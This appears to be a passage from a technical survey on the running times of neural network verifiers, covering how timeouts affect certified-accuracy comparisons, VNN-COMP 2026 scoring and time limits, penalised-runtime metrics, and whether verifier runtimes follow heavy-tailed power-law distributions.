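The effect is much bigger when the comparison is with almost no search. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a verified accuracy of 63.24% with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues quote 51.35% for the same network with quick bounds alone, so the search added almost 12 points. At 8/255, it added only 0.8 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%. This matches the pattern in the six networks, where timeouts were much more common at 2/255 than at 8/255.

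Search can also change which networks look best. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between verified accuracy from quick bounds and from the full search, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, it was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. The groups were small, with 12 and 10 networks, and included only networks that had already done well on quick bounds, so the correlation might be higher across all the networks they trained. Still, a short limit that preserves rankings in one setting may not preserve them in another.

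Researchers may even leave a network out of an evaluation because verifying it would take too much computation. On downscaled ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks whose training put enough weight on the bounds. They acknowledge that this choice favoured one of the methods they were comparing and suspect that some of the excluded networks would have offered better trade-offs.

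### Is it safe to count timeouts as failures?

For a single network, the usual convention of counting timeouts as unverified is safe. It gives a lower bound, and someone deciding whether to rely on the network has good reason to prefer a cautious figure.

Counting timeouts as failures gives a lower bound on each network's robustness, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the true difference, because each bound may fall short of the true value by a different amount. Counting the wide network's timeouts as failures can understate its robustness, which favors the standard network in a comparison. To show that the standard network is more robust, its lower bound would have to exceed the wide network's upper bound, but the standard network's lower bound of 66.04% is well below the wide network's upper bound of 74.61%.

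One could reply that certified training is meant to make robustness easier to prove. A user who needs a proof for each image gains nothing from robustness that no verifier can establish in time. Ladner and colleagues similarly write that better training has limited practical value if nobody can obtain the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

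I find this convincing as a reason to measure $A(T)$, but $A(T)$ is then an exact measure of how many images a particular verifier can prove on a particular machine within a particular time. The standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 does lead by 5.76 points on that measure, but this doesn't show that it is more robust. A paper that gives the verifier, hardware, time limit and number of timeouts lets readers compare networks on either basis, and counting the timeouts takes no extra work.

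## How do time limits shape benchmarks and tool rankings?

The ranking of two verifiers can depend on the time limit, as can the ranking of two networks. In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its queries and their time limits. These choices and the rules for scoring answers and timeouts affect which tools do well.

### Points, penalties and the 2026 standings

Ladner and colleagues describe the scoring for 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". On each benchmark, the organisers divide every tool's points by the highest total any tool achieved, so the best tool scores 100. A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, with a maximum of 2,400 in the main track. The top ten were:

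| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
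| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |

Vibecheck was a newcomer that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Bright solved more queries than NNV or CORA but finished behind both. Of the 2,048 queries it solved, 937 were in safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries but counts no more than any other benchmark. Each safeNLP query is worth about 0.09 points of the final score, while each of the 12 queries in Cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, is worth 8.3. A timeout on Cersyve therefore loses a tool as many points as 90 timeouts on safeNLP. In another small benchmark, on traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 queries and Vibecheck solved 22. Those 14 extra answers were worth 38.9 points, more than half of the gap between first and second place.

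The penalty makes a timeout much cheaper than a mistake. If a tool has an answer that is correct with probability $p$, giving it beats staying silent only when

$$10p > 150(1-p),$$

which means $p$ must be above 93.75%. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, solved 963 safeNLP queries but scored zero on the benchmark because of 86 penalties. If it had timed out on those 86 queries instead, it would have scored 89.2 there and taken third place from PyRAT by about one point.

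The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can escape a penalty if every other tool times out. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If the range it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They still helped it get a full score on two benchmarks, where they matched other tools' answers.

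### The time bonus

In 2021 and 2022, the competition also awarded extra points for speed. It had stopped by 2024, when *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reported no time bonus "as opposed to previous years". This phrase doesn't show that the change came in 2024, because *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) uses it again about 2025.

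A speed bonus mainly affects benchmarks where the time limit doesn't matter. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. A bonus would have separated them there, often because of a difference of a second or two, and the result would have depended on how accurately the organisers corrected for start-up time. They measured start-up times of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck. Under the current rules, they use these measurements only to adjust each tool's time limit.

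If the time limit is 100 seconds and there is no bonus for speed, a tool earns as many points for an answer after one second as for an answer after 99. A developer can therefore start every run with a slow, thorough attack without losing points, as long as enough time remains for the search. The added running time would matter a great deal to someone with 10,000 images to verify.

### Six hours per benchmark

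Proposers can give each query its own limit, but the limits in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. With equal limits, this allows six queries of an hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes. Eleven of the 24 main-track benchmarks come to 6.0 hours, and another five to between 5.3 and 5.8 hours. These are some of the combinations that proposers chose:

| Benchmark | Queries | Average limit per query | Total |
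|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 1,200 s | 6.0 h |

According to the benchmark descriptions, the time limits for ACAS Xu and the traffic signs were set to fit the cap. The ACAS Xu limit of 116 seconds is six hours divided by 186 queries. The first verifiers needed days for some of these queries, but the limit is generous for the best current ones. PyRAT's slowest answer took about 25 seconds, so it would have scored the same with a limit of 30 seconds.

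Some benchmarks exceed the cap on total time. The limits for LinearizeNN, a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, add up to 15 hours, and those for ml4acopf, on power grids, add up to 11.5 hours. Nine tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries, so the extra time doesn't separate the leading tools on that benchmark.

Some benchmark proposers deliberately choose short limits. The CORA team set limits that average 30 seconds and total only 1.5 hours, because they want to encourage fast methods and argue that spending several days verifying one query is often hard to justify. Their benchmark compares networks from three training methods, two of which aim to make verification easier.

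### Choosing the queries

Proposers also decide how many easy and hard queries to include. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a quick bound could prove robust, and kept some with counterexamples to catch unsound tools. Removing the easy images makes differences between tools look larger than they would on the full test set. For example, if the quick bound can prove half of all images robust, and two tools solve 80% and 60% of the rest, the gap is 20 percentage points on the filtered benchmark. On the full set, the tools solve 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points.

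The time limit in TLL Verify Bench determines how many queries the benchmark includes. The benchmark draws on 240 networks of eight sizes and includes as many as fit into six hours. In 2026 it had 32 queries, with limits of about ten minutes each. Halving the limit would allow up to 72 queries, so two editions with different limits would test different sets of networks.

ReluSplitter makes queries harder without changing what the network computes. Its proposers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, argue that many existing queries are too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. Their program takes an existing query and turns stable neurons into unstable ones. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is just $z$. We can replace it using the identity

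$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

The network's output is unchanged for every input, but the verifier must now handle two unstable neurons instead of none. A query's difficulty therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

The ReluSplitter benchmark combines original queries with harder versions, which get three times the original time limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 queries, while SuperSimple, which does no branch and bound, solved 52. The results still show a gap between tools with and without branch and bound, but the top two tools are now tied.

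α,β-CROWN had already timed out on 18 of the 60 queries in Challenging Certified Training when the proposer selected them. This puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because the proposer made no such selection against other tools. On query 39, for example, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds while α,β-CROWN gave no answer. α,β-CROWN still won the benchmark, by 38 queries to 33.

The limits in the competition were also shorter than the 1,000 seconds in the selection runs. The competition allowed six hours for 60 queries, an average of 360 seconds each. The limits must have varied, because NeuralSAT solved query 16 in 531 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed on at least four of the 42 queries it had solved in the selection runs. The shorter limits are a likely reason, though the machine and the tool's settings may also have differed.

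### How two tools swap places

Queries 10 to 29 of the same benchmark show how much the time limit can matter. The table counts how many of these 20 queries each tool would have solved if the organisers had stopped the published runs earlier.

| Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 | 5 |
| 30 s | 9 | 5 |
| 100 s | 9 | 10 |
| Actual limits | 12 | 10 |

The lead changes three times as the time limit increases. Vibecheck leads first because it finds two counterexamples within five seconds that take α,β-CROWN 12 and 20 seconds. α,β-CROWN then takes the lead by completing four proofs in 11 to 29 seconds, each of which takes Vibecheck more than 30. Vibecheck regains the lead by completing those four proofs and proving query 16 in 75 seconds, which takes α,β-CROWN 181 seconds. α,β-CROWN finishes ahead because it proves two queries, in 298 and 481 seconds, that Vibecheck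 never solves.

Twenty queries are too few to say which tool is better in general. The shorter limits are also hypothetical, because each tool receives the time limit as an input and could plan its stages differently for a shorter one. In the ACAS Xu results, for example, NeuralSAT took about 11 seconds or more for every proof, even on queries that other tools proved in under a second, which suggests that it spends a fixed time on something else first. NeuralSAT solved 183 queries at the actual limit, but cutting its runs off at 10 seconds would leave it with at most 44 answers, all counterexamples, against SuperSimple's 92. With a real 10-second limit, its developers would presumably have shortened the first stage.

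A cactus plot is more informative than a single count of solved queries because the two tools' curves cross wherever the lead changes. But the plot doesn't show whether both tools solved the same queries, since the tenth-fastest query for one tool may not be the tenth-fastest for the other.

### Putting a number on a timeout

Researchers often want a single figure that combines running time with the number of queries solved. The simplest is the average time over solved queries, but it can make a tool look slower because it solved more. Under the actual limits, α,β-CROWN averaged 89 seconds on its 12 solved queries and Vibecheck averaged 29 seconds on its 10. α,β-CROWN solved those 10 too, also in 29 seconds on average, so the difference comes entirely from the two queries that only α,β-CROWN solved.

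A penalised average running time, or PAR score, avoids this by including the timeouts. PAR-2 counts each timeout as twice the time limit, and PAR-10 counts it as ten times the limit. If $N$ is the number of queries, $T$ the time limit, $m$ the number of timeouts and $t_i$ the running time of solved query $i$, then

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + k\,m\,T\right).$$

A lower score is better. For the same 20 queries with a limit of 100 seconds, the measures disagree:

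| Measure | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 9 | 10 | Vibecheck |
| Average over solved queries | 12.5 s | 29.1 s | α,β-CROWN |
| PAR-1 | 60.6 s | 64.6 s | α,β-CROWN |
| PAR-2 | 115.6 s | 114.6 s | Vibecheck |
| PAR-10 | 556 s | 515 s | Vibecheck |

Vibecheck has one timeout fewer, but it spent 179 seconds more on the queries it solved. It therefore wins only if a timeout counts as more than 179 seconds, or 1.79 times the limit, so it loses under PAR-1 and narrowly wins under PAR-2. The right factor depends on how much the person comparing the tools minds a missing answer, not on any fact about the queries. As the factor grows, the ranking approaches the order by number of solved queries, with running time only breaking ties.

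One can also count the queries on which each tool was faster, with a tie if both time out. With a 100-second limit, Vibecheck wins six queries and α,β-CROWN wins four. This method limits the influence of very long runs, because a query counts once whether the difference is one second or ninety. But it gives small differences too much weight. If gaps under five seconds count as ties, three of Vibecheck's wins become ties and α,β-CROWN leads four to three.

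For comparing verifiers, the number of queries solved at several time limits is a better summary than any one of these averages. It doesn't require a made-up running time for queries that time out, and readers can choose the limit closest to their own. A PAR score is more useful when a program has to choose between tools or settings and needs a single number to minimise.

### The case for short limits and for long ones

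Short limits save a lot of computing time. The limits in the 2026 main track add up to 132 hours, so 13 tools could use at most about 1,700 machine hours. With 1,000 seconds for every query, as in many certified-training papers, the maximum would be about 12,200 hours. Actual use would be lower because many queries finish early, but those that time out would use the full limit. Ladner and colleagues already say that running every entry on rented machines is expensive, and have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools elsewhere.

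Shorter limits also leave room for more queries, so the results depend less on which queries happen to be chosen. If a tool can solve half of all queries of some kind, its result on a random sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Six hours allows 60 queries at 360 seconds each or 216 at 100 seconds, which cuts the standard error to about 3.4 points. On benchmarks like Marabou, where verifiers solved at most 3% of the queries after the first 10 seconds, the larger sample is far more useful than the extra time per query.

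The case for long limits is strongest when tools keep solving queries late in the run. In the 20-query example, a limit of 100 seconds would have missed a quarter of α,β-CROWN's answers and put the other tool ahead. Those results would also be a poor guide for someone who plans to run the verifier for 1,000 seconds per image. A long run also provides the results for shorter limits with almost no extra work, as long as the organisers publish the time for each query.

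The rules already allow limits to differ within a benchmark, so a proposer could compromise by giving most queries a short limit and a random few a much longer one. If tools rarely solved those few after the short limit had passed, the ranking on the rest would probably hold for longer runs too. The random choice matters because a proposer who gave extra time only to queries that looked promising would overestimate how much the time helps.

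## Are these running times heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense?

The running times of neural network verifiers may be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but no published study appears to have fitted a probability distribution to them. The label "heavy-tailed" is therefore based on verification's resemblance to other kinds of search. The mathematical definition is still useful, because researchers could use it to predict what happens when the time limit changes and then check the prediction.

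### Power-law tails

A running time $X$ has a power-law tail if, for large $t$,

$$P(X > t) \approx C\,t^{-a}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $a$. Here $P(X>t)$ is the share of queries still unsolved at time $t$. The constant $a$, called the tail index, determines how quickly that share falls. Multiplying the time limit by 10 always divides the unsolved share by $10^a$, whether the limit goes from 10 seconds to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail.

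The mean running time is the area under the curve of unsolved queries, and it is infinite if $a \le 1$. The variance is infinite if $a \le 2$. When the mean is infinite, the sample average never settles, because occasionally a new run takes about as long as all the earlier ones combined.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a randomized solver 10,000 times on one puzzle, an 11-by-11 grid to fill so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, a point at which the solver undoes a choice, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The median number of backtracks soon settled at 1, while the mean kept jumping as they added runs.

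Researchers don't agree on what to call such tails. Gomes and colleagues reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws with $a$ below 2. *Bayes DistNet* (2020), on predicting the running times of randomized algorithms, uses the term for any tail without an exponential bound. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, note the inconsistency and use "long-tailed" for distributions in which

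$$\frac{P(X > x+y)}{P(X > x)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } y > 0.$$

If running times follow a power law, then the longer a run has lasted, the closer it is to certain that it will last another minute. The same is true of the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve. From here on, "heavy-tailed" refers only to power laws.

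### An example with $a = 0.5$

Suppose that every query takes at least 1 second and that $a = 0.5$, so the unsolved share at time $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$. The median is 4 seconds, because $1/\sqrt{4}$ is one half. With a time limit of $T$ seconds, the verifier spends an average of

$$1 + \int_1^T \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2\sqrt{T} - 1 \text{ seconds}$$

on each query, including the timeouts.

| Time limit | Unsolved | Mean time spent per query | Mean over solved queries |
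|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 10% | 19 s | 10 s |
| 1,000 s | 3.2% | 62 s | 32 s |
| 10,000 s | 1% | 199 s | 100 s |

The mean time per query grows tenfold from the first row to the last, although the verifier, the machine and the queries are the same. An average under a time limit therefore depends partly on the limit. Leaving out the timeouts doesn't remove this dependence, since the mean over solved queries is exactly $\sqrt{T}$. The median stays at 4 seconds throughout.

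Average times can also make a stronger verifier look slower, so *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) plots the number of queries solved against time instead. A tail this heavy makes the average misleading even for comparing a verifier with itself.

Even a simple process can produce an index of 0.5. Suppose a walk starts at zero and moves one step left or right on each coin toss. The number of steps until it first returns to zero has a power-law tail with $a = 0.5$. When Gomes and colleagues simulated 10,000 of these walks, half returned within two steps, but 1% took more than 5,000 and about 0.1% took more than 200,000.

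### Telling the curves apart on a log-log plot

Taking logarithms of the power law gives $\log P(X>t) = \log C - a \log t$. A power law therefore appears as a straight line with slope $-a$ when we plot the unsolved share against time on logarithmic axes.

An exponential tail, $P(X>t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, arises when an unfinished run has the same chance of finishing in every second, however long it has already lasted. On the same plot, this tail bends downward and then drops steeply. A log-normal tail also bends downward, but so gradually that part of it can look straight.

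The table compares the example with an exponential and a log-normal distribution that have the same median. The log-normal also matches the example's share unsolved at 100 seconds, which requires the natural logarithm of the running time to have a standard deviation of 2.51.

| Time | Power law | Log-normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 s | 32% | 36% | 18% |
| 100 s | 10% | 10% | 0.000003% |
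| 1,000 s | 3.2% | 1.4% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 s | 1% | 0.09% | practically 0 |

From 10 to 100 seconds, the average slope is −0.50 for the power law and −0.55 for the log-normal, a difference that would be hard to see by eye. The log-normal's average slope then steepens to −0.85 from 100 to 1,000 seconds and −1.18 from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds. The log-normal has a mean of about 94 seconds, while the power law's mean is infinite.

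If most queries in a benchmark take seconds and several percent are still unsolved after many minutes, the running times can't come from a single exponential distribution. They could still come from a mixture, such as an easy group of queries that all finish quickly and a hard group that would each take days. In that case, the fraction of unsolved queries drops early and then stays nearly flat until the hard group starts to finish.

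### Spread across queries and spread across runs

The same table of running times can come from two different situations. In one, each query has a fixed running time that stays the same on every run, so the power law describes the spread across queries. In the other, all the queries are equally hard, but the verifier makes random choices. Each run then draws a new running time from the same power law, which describes the spread across runs.

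With a limit of 100 seconds, 10% of queries time out in both cases. If the researcher reruns those queries with new random choices, none finish in the first case and about 90% finish in the second. Whether a restart can help therefore depends on the kind of spread.

Competition tables record one run per query, so they mix the variation between queries with any randomness in the verifier. Gomes and colleagues wanted to isolate the variation due to the solver, so they focused on many runs of a single problem. Their estimates of $a$ for eight combinations of problem and solver ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, all values for which the mean is infinite. These results concern scheduling, planning and similar problems, so they don't establish that verifiers behave the same way.

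All eight came from problems that have a solution. Gomes and colleagues never found a heavy tail on problems without one, and the two they plotted were best described by a gamma and a normal distribution. In verification, a counterexample corresponds to a solution, so a query whose property holds is like a problem without one. If the analogy is sound, heavy tails across runs would appear mainly on queries that have counterexamples, and any experiment should separate the two kinds of query.

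There is very little evidence on how much verifiers' results vary between runs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, reports running α,β-CROWN, the only verifier tested that takes a seed as input, with five random seeds. On one network, the share of hidden counterexamples it found ranged from 55.6% to 66.7%, while every ordinary query timed out under every seed. The seed evidently changes some outcomes, but five seeds are far too few to reveal a heavy tail, and these results are outcomes rather than running times.

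### Estimating $a$ when some queries time out

Censoring hides running times beyond the time limit. In the example with a limit of 100 seconds, a tenth of the queries time out. Half of those would finish by 400 seconds under the power law and by about 250 seconds under the matching log-normal. One query in a thousand would take more than 11 days under the power law, compared with 2.6 hours under the log-normal.

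Timeouts still carry information about $a$. If $X$ follows a power law above some minimum $x_{\min}$, then $\ln(X/x_{\min})$ has an exponential distribution with rate $a$. We can therefore estimate $a$ as an engineer estimates a failure rate, by dividing the number of failures by the total time on test, including the time of machines that haven't failed yet. With solved queries as the "failures" and time measured in logarithms, the estimate is

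$$\hat a = \frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\!\big(\min(x_i, T)/x_{\min}\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries that last longer than $x_{\min}$ and $m$ is the number of these solved within the limit $T$. This is the value of $a$ that makes the observed data most likely.

For 1,000 queries from the example and a limit of 100 seconds, $m$ is about 900. The logarithms of the solved times sum to about 1,340, and the 100 timeouts add $100 \times \ln 100$, or about 460. The estimate is therefore $900/1{,}800 = 0.5$, which matches the true value, with a standard error of about $\hat a/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.017.

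Leaving out the timeouts would give $900/1{,}340$, or 0.67. Counting them as finished at 100 seconds would give $1{,}000/1{,}800$, or 0.56. Both shortcuts make the tail look lighter than it is. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a program that chooses a solver for each logic problem, warns that both introduce bias and recommends treating the time limit as a lower bound on the true running time.

Gomes and colleagues used almost the same formula. They stopped runs at a fixed limit, usually a million backtracks, replaced $T$ with the longest finished run, and set $x_{\min}$ so that only about the slowest 30% of runs counted.

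The formula gives very different estimates when applied to published verification times. On Cifar Bias Field, VeriNet ran for more than 10 seconds on 16 of its 72 queries and solved 14 of those 16. If the other two ran to the time limit, the grouped times give an $\hat a$ between 0.60 and 0.66, with a standard error of about 0.17. Even if the tail is a power law, these data are barely enough to determine whether its mean is infinite.

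On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved at most 15 of the about 320 queries still unsolved after 10 seconds, which gives an $\hat a$ of about 0.01. Taken literally, this estimate means that halving the number of unsolved queries would require a time limit roughly $10^{30}$ times as long. A mixture of easy and very hard queries is a more plausible explanation than a single power law. A power law that starts at 1 second and matches the 61% unsolved at 600 seconds would leave 84% unsolved at 10 seconds, but the true share was at most 64%.

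### Why one time limit isn't enough

The formula returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law. Suppose the running times come from the log-normal in the table, and a researcher with a limit of 100 seconds applies the formula to the queries that last more than 10 seconds. With plenty of data, the estimate would be 0.52, almost the same as the 0.50 from the true power law. A line that looks straight and has a plausible slope therefore doesn't rule out a log-normal.

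The number of timeouts at a single limit is even less informative, since it gives only one point on the curve and any of these families can fit that point. A full list of running times gives the curve up to the limit, but the two tails differ mostly beyond the limit. At 10 seconds they differ by 4 percentage points, less than the standard error of 6 points for a benchmark of 60 queries.

A much longer time limit makes the difference visible. If the researcher raises the limit to 10,000 seconds and applies the formula only to queries that run for more than 100 seconds, the estimate stays at 0.50 for the power law but rises to 0.84 for the log-normal.

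### Where a power law would have to stop

For a ReLU network, the true mean running time must be finite, because a search over $k$ unstable neurons has at most $2^k$ fully split cases. A power law can hold only over a range of times, and beyond this range the curve must fall to zero. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their solvers and call the result a "truncated" heavy tail. They argue that the power law is still a good approximation because searches on problems of realistic size rarely come close to exploring the whole tree.

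The tail can extend very far before it ends. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake report in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that the average number of unstable neurons per query ranged from 55 to 546 across five MNIST networks at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Even 55 unstable neurons allow $2^{55}$ cases, or about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$. A verifier that handled a million cases per second would need more than a thousand years to examine them all. If the power law in the example held up to that time and then stopped, the mean running time would be finite but more than four days, while the median would be 4 seconds.

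Kaulen and colleagues found that the number of unstable neurons did little to help predict which queries would time out. They suppose this is because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole tree. But when a query has only ten unstable neurons, the search can finish the tree almost at once. Pooling such queries with harder ones would bend the curve for reasons unrelated to the tail.

Fixed overhead also narrows the usable range of running times at the low end. If loading the network takes several seconds and the timeout is 600 seconds, barely two factors of ten remain in which to look for a straight line on a log-log plot. Gomes and colleagues avoided this problem by counting backtracks instead of seconds, which let them follow some tails over several factors of ten.

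### The closest existing studies, and an experiment that would decide

Some papers plot the relevant data without fitting a distribution to it. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how search tree size varies across its queries. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) plots how long general software verifiers take to reach a verdict, with a 900-second limit. Almost a third of the inconclusive verdicts came in the first seconds, so those were not timeouts.

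Kaulen and colleagues predicted the running times of individual queries from measurements taken after 10 seconds, using a machine-learning model that assumes no particular distribution. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 on the network 5 100 but 0.59 on Marabou. They judged the method too unreliable for practical use.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured the largest $\epsilon$ at which each image is provably safe. They found support for a log-normal distribution of these values on 11 of 12 MNIST networks, but the values don't measure how long the proofs took.

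Wörz and Lorenz's study of local search is a good model for a proper test. Local search tries to make a logical formula true by changing one variable at a time. From each starting formula, they made 5,000 versions with the same meaning by adding redundant clauses, and they solved each version 100 times with different seeds. They averaged the number of variable changes for each version, fitted a log-normal distribution to the 5,000 averages, and tested the fit statistically. The project took 80 years of processor time.

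For the simplest of their three solvers, the test rejected the log-normal on 5 of 230 formulas, fewer than the 11 or 12 expected by chance at the 5% level. For a second solver, it rejected 7 of 55, more than chance would explain. One example shows why the far tail needs a separate check. The fitted curve was indistinguishable from the data on an ordinary plot, but a log-log plot showed that the longest runs were more common than the log-normal predicted, and the test rejected the fit with a p-value of about 0.01.

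Wörz and Lorenz averaged over seeds, which removes most of the spread across runs. A verification study that adapts their design to measure this spread should keep every run. It should also fit a power law and a log-normal to the same data and compare them, because Wörz and Lorenz tested only the log-normal, and other distributions might also pass such a test.

To measure spread across runs, researchers could take a few dozen queries that need branch and bound, about half of them with counterexamples, and run each query 1,000 times with different seeds. If the seed affects too little of the search, they could also shuffle the neurons within each layer, which may change the order of the splits without changing the network's function. They should record the number of cases examined as well as the time, and note whether each unsolved run reached its limit or crashed.

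Measuring the spread across queries would require one run on each of at least 1,000 test images, including the easy ones. Researchers would fit a power law and a log-normal to the running times with a limit of 100 seconds, record each one's prediction for 10,000 seconds, and then let the unfinished searches continue. For 1,000 queries from the example, the power law predicts that about ten would remain unsolved after 10,000 seconds, while the log-normal predicts one. The runs would take about 55 hours on one machine. A benchmark like Marabou would take far longer, since its 307 unsolved queries alone could use over 850 hours.

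An easier first step would be to fit both distributions to each tool's times from the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues publish in a public repository. But the fit would probably not distinguish between the two, because the competition uses short time limits and hand-picked queries.

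## Why does tree search produce very long runs?

Tree search can run for a very long time after one poor choice near the top of the tree, because it then has to work through everything below that choice, and each extra level multiplies the work. Researchers developed this explanation in the 1990s and 2000s for puzzles, timetables and logical formulas. It only partly applies to neural network verification, because a verifier that is proving a property has to prove every case, in whatever order.

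### Hard problems among easy ones

The first clue to why tree search produces very long runs came from constraint problems that should have been easy. In a constraint problem, a program chooses values for a set of variables without breaking any rule, for example by colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. The program usually finds a solution quickly if there are few rules, and if there are many, it soon runs into contradictions and can show that no solution exists. The hardest problems tend to lie between these cases, near the point where a small change in the number of rules determines whether most problems have a solution.

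In 1994, Hogg and Williams, working on graph colouring, and Gent and Walsh, working on logical formulas, found that a few loosely constrained problems took longer than even the boundary problems. Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, recount that later researchers could often solve these problems easily after renaming the variables. Renaming leaves the problem unchanged but can change which variable the program picks first, so the difficulty came from the combination of problem and program. Gomes and Walsh (2006), in *Randomness and Structure*, attribute this difficulty to mistakes in the program's early choices.

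Hogg and Williams ran a deterministic program on many different problems, so their results show spread across queries rather than across runs.

### Ten thousand runs on one problem

In 1997, Gomes, Selman and Crato reported heavy-tailed running times across many runs on a single problem, and they extended the work with Kautz in 2000. A solver normally rates the variables and branches on the best one. In the 2000 experiments, Gomes and colleagues made the solver choose at random among all variables rated within a set percentage of the best. The solver still kept track of the values it had tried, so it would eventually find a solution or prove that none existed.

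On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found one after a million. The tails looked close to straight on log-log plots, and the estimates of the tail index $a$ were:

| Problem | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Latin square, 11 by 11, 30% filled in | 0.47 |
| Latin square, 15 by 15, 30% filled in | 0.32 |
| Latin square, 15 by 15, 40% filled in | 0.15 |
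| Latin square, 30 by 30, 55% filled in | 0.39 |
| School timetabling | 0.22 |
| Delivery planning, solver Satz | 0.36 |
| Delivery planning, solver Relsat | 0.67 |
| Register allocation (a task in compiling programs) | 0.10 |

Increasing the time limit tenfold reduces the number of unfinished runs by only about a fifth if the tail index is 0.10, but by almost four fifths if it is 0.67.

Satz and Relsat ran on the same delivery problem. When Relsat reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and goes back to them, which probably explains why its tail is lighter than Satz's. Stronger reasoning at each step can also reduce heavy tails. When the solver for Latin squares checked each row and column as a whole, the heavy tail disappeared on small squares because they required almost no search. The heavy tail returned on larger squares, including the 30-by-30 square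 in the table.

### How dead subtrees produce a power law

Suppose that a solver makes a wrong choice early on, so that no solution exists below it. The part of the tree below that choice is a dead subtree, and the solver has to explore all of it before it can go back. Let $D$ be the depth of the dead subtree, and make two assumptions:

- The probability that the depth is at least $d$ is $p^d$, for some $p$ below 1.
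- Exploring a dead subtree of depth $d$ costs $b^d$ steps, where $b$ is the number of branches that survive at each level.

The cost exceeds $t$ when $b^D > t$, or equivalently when $D > \ln t/\ln b$. If we ignore the rounding of depths to whole numbers, then

$$P(\text{cost} > t) = p^{\ln t/\ln b} = t^{-\ln(1/p)/\ln b}.$$

This is a power law with index $a = \ln(1/p)/\ln b$. With $b = 2$ and $p = 0.71$, the index is about 0.5.

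| Depth | Probability of at least this depth | Cost at this depth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | about 1,000 steps |
| 20 | 0.11% | about 1 million steps |
| 30 | 0.0035% | about 1 billion steps |

Each additional level makes the mistake 0.71 times as likely but doubles the work it causes, so its contribution to the mean work grows by a factor of $0.71 \times 2 = 1.42$ per level. If depth has no limit, the mean is infinite. It would be finite only if $pb$ were below 1, which for $p = 0.71$ requires $b$ to be below about 1.41. A solver might achieve this by closing many branches as soon as it creates them.

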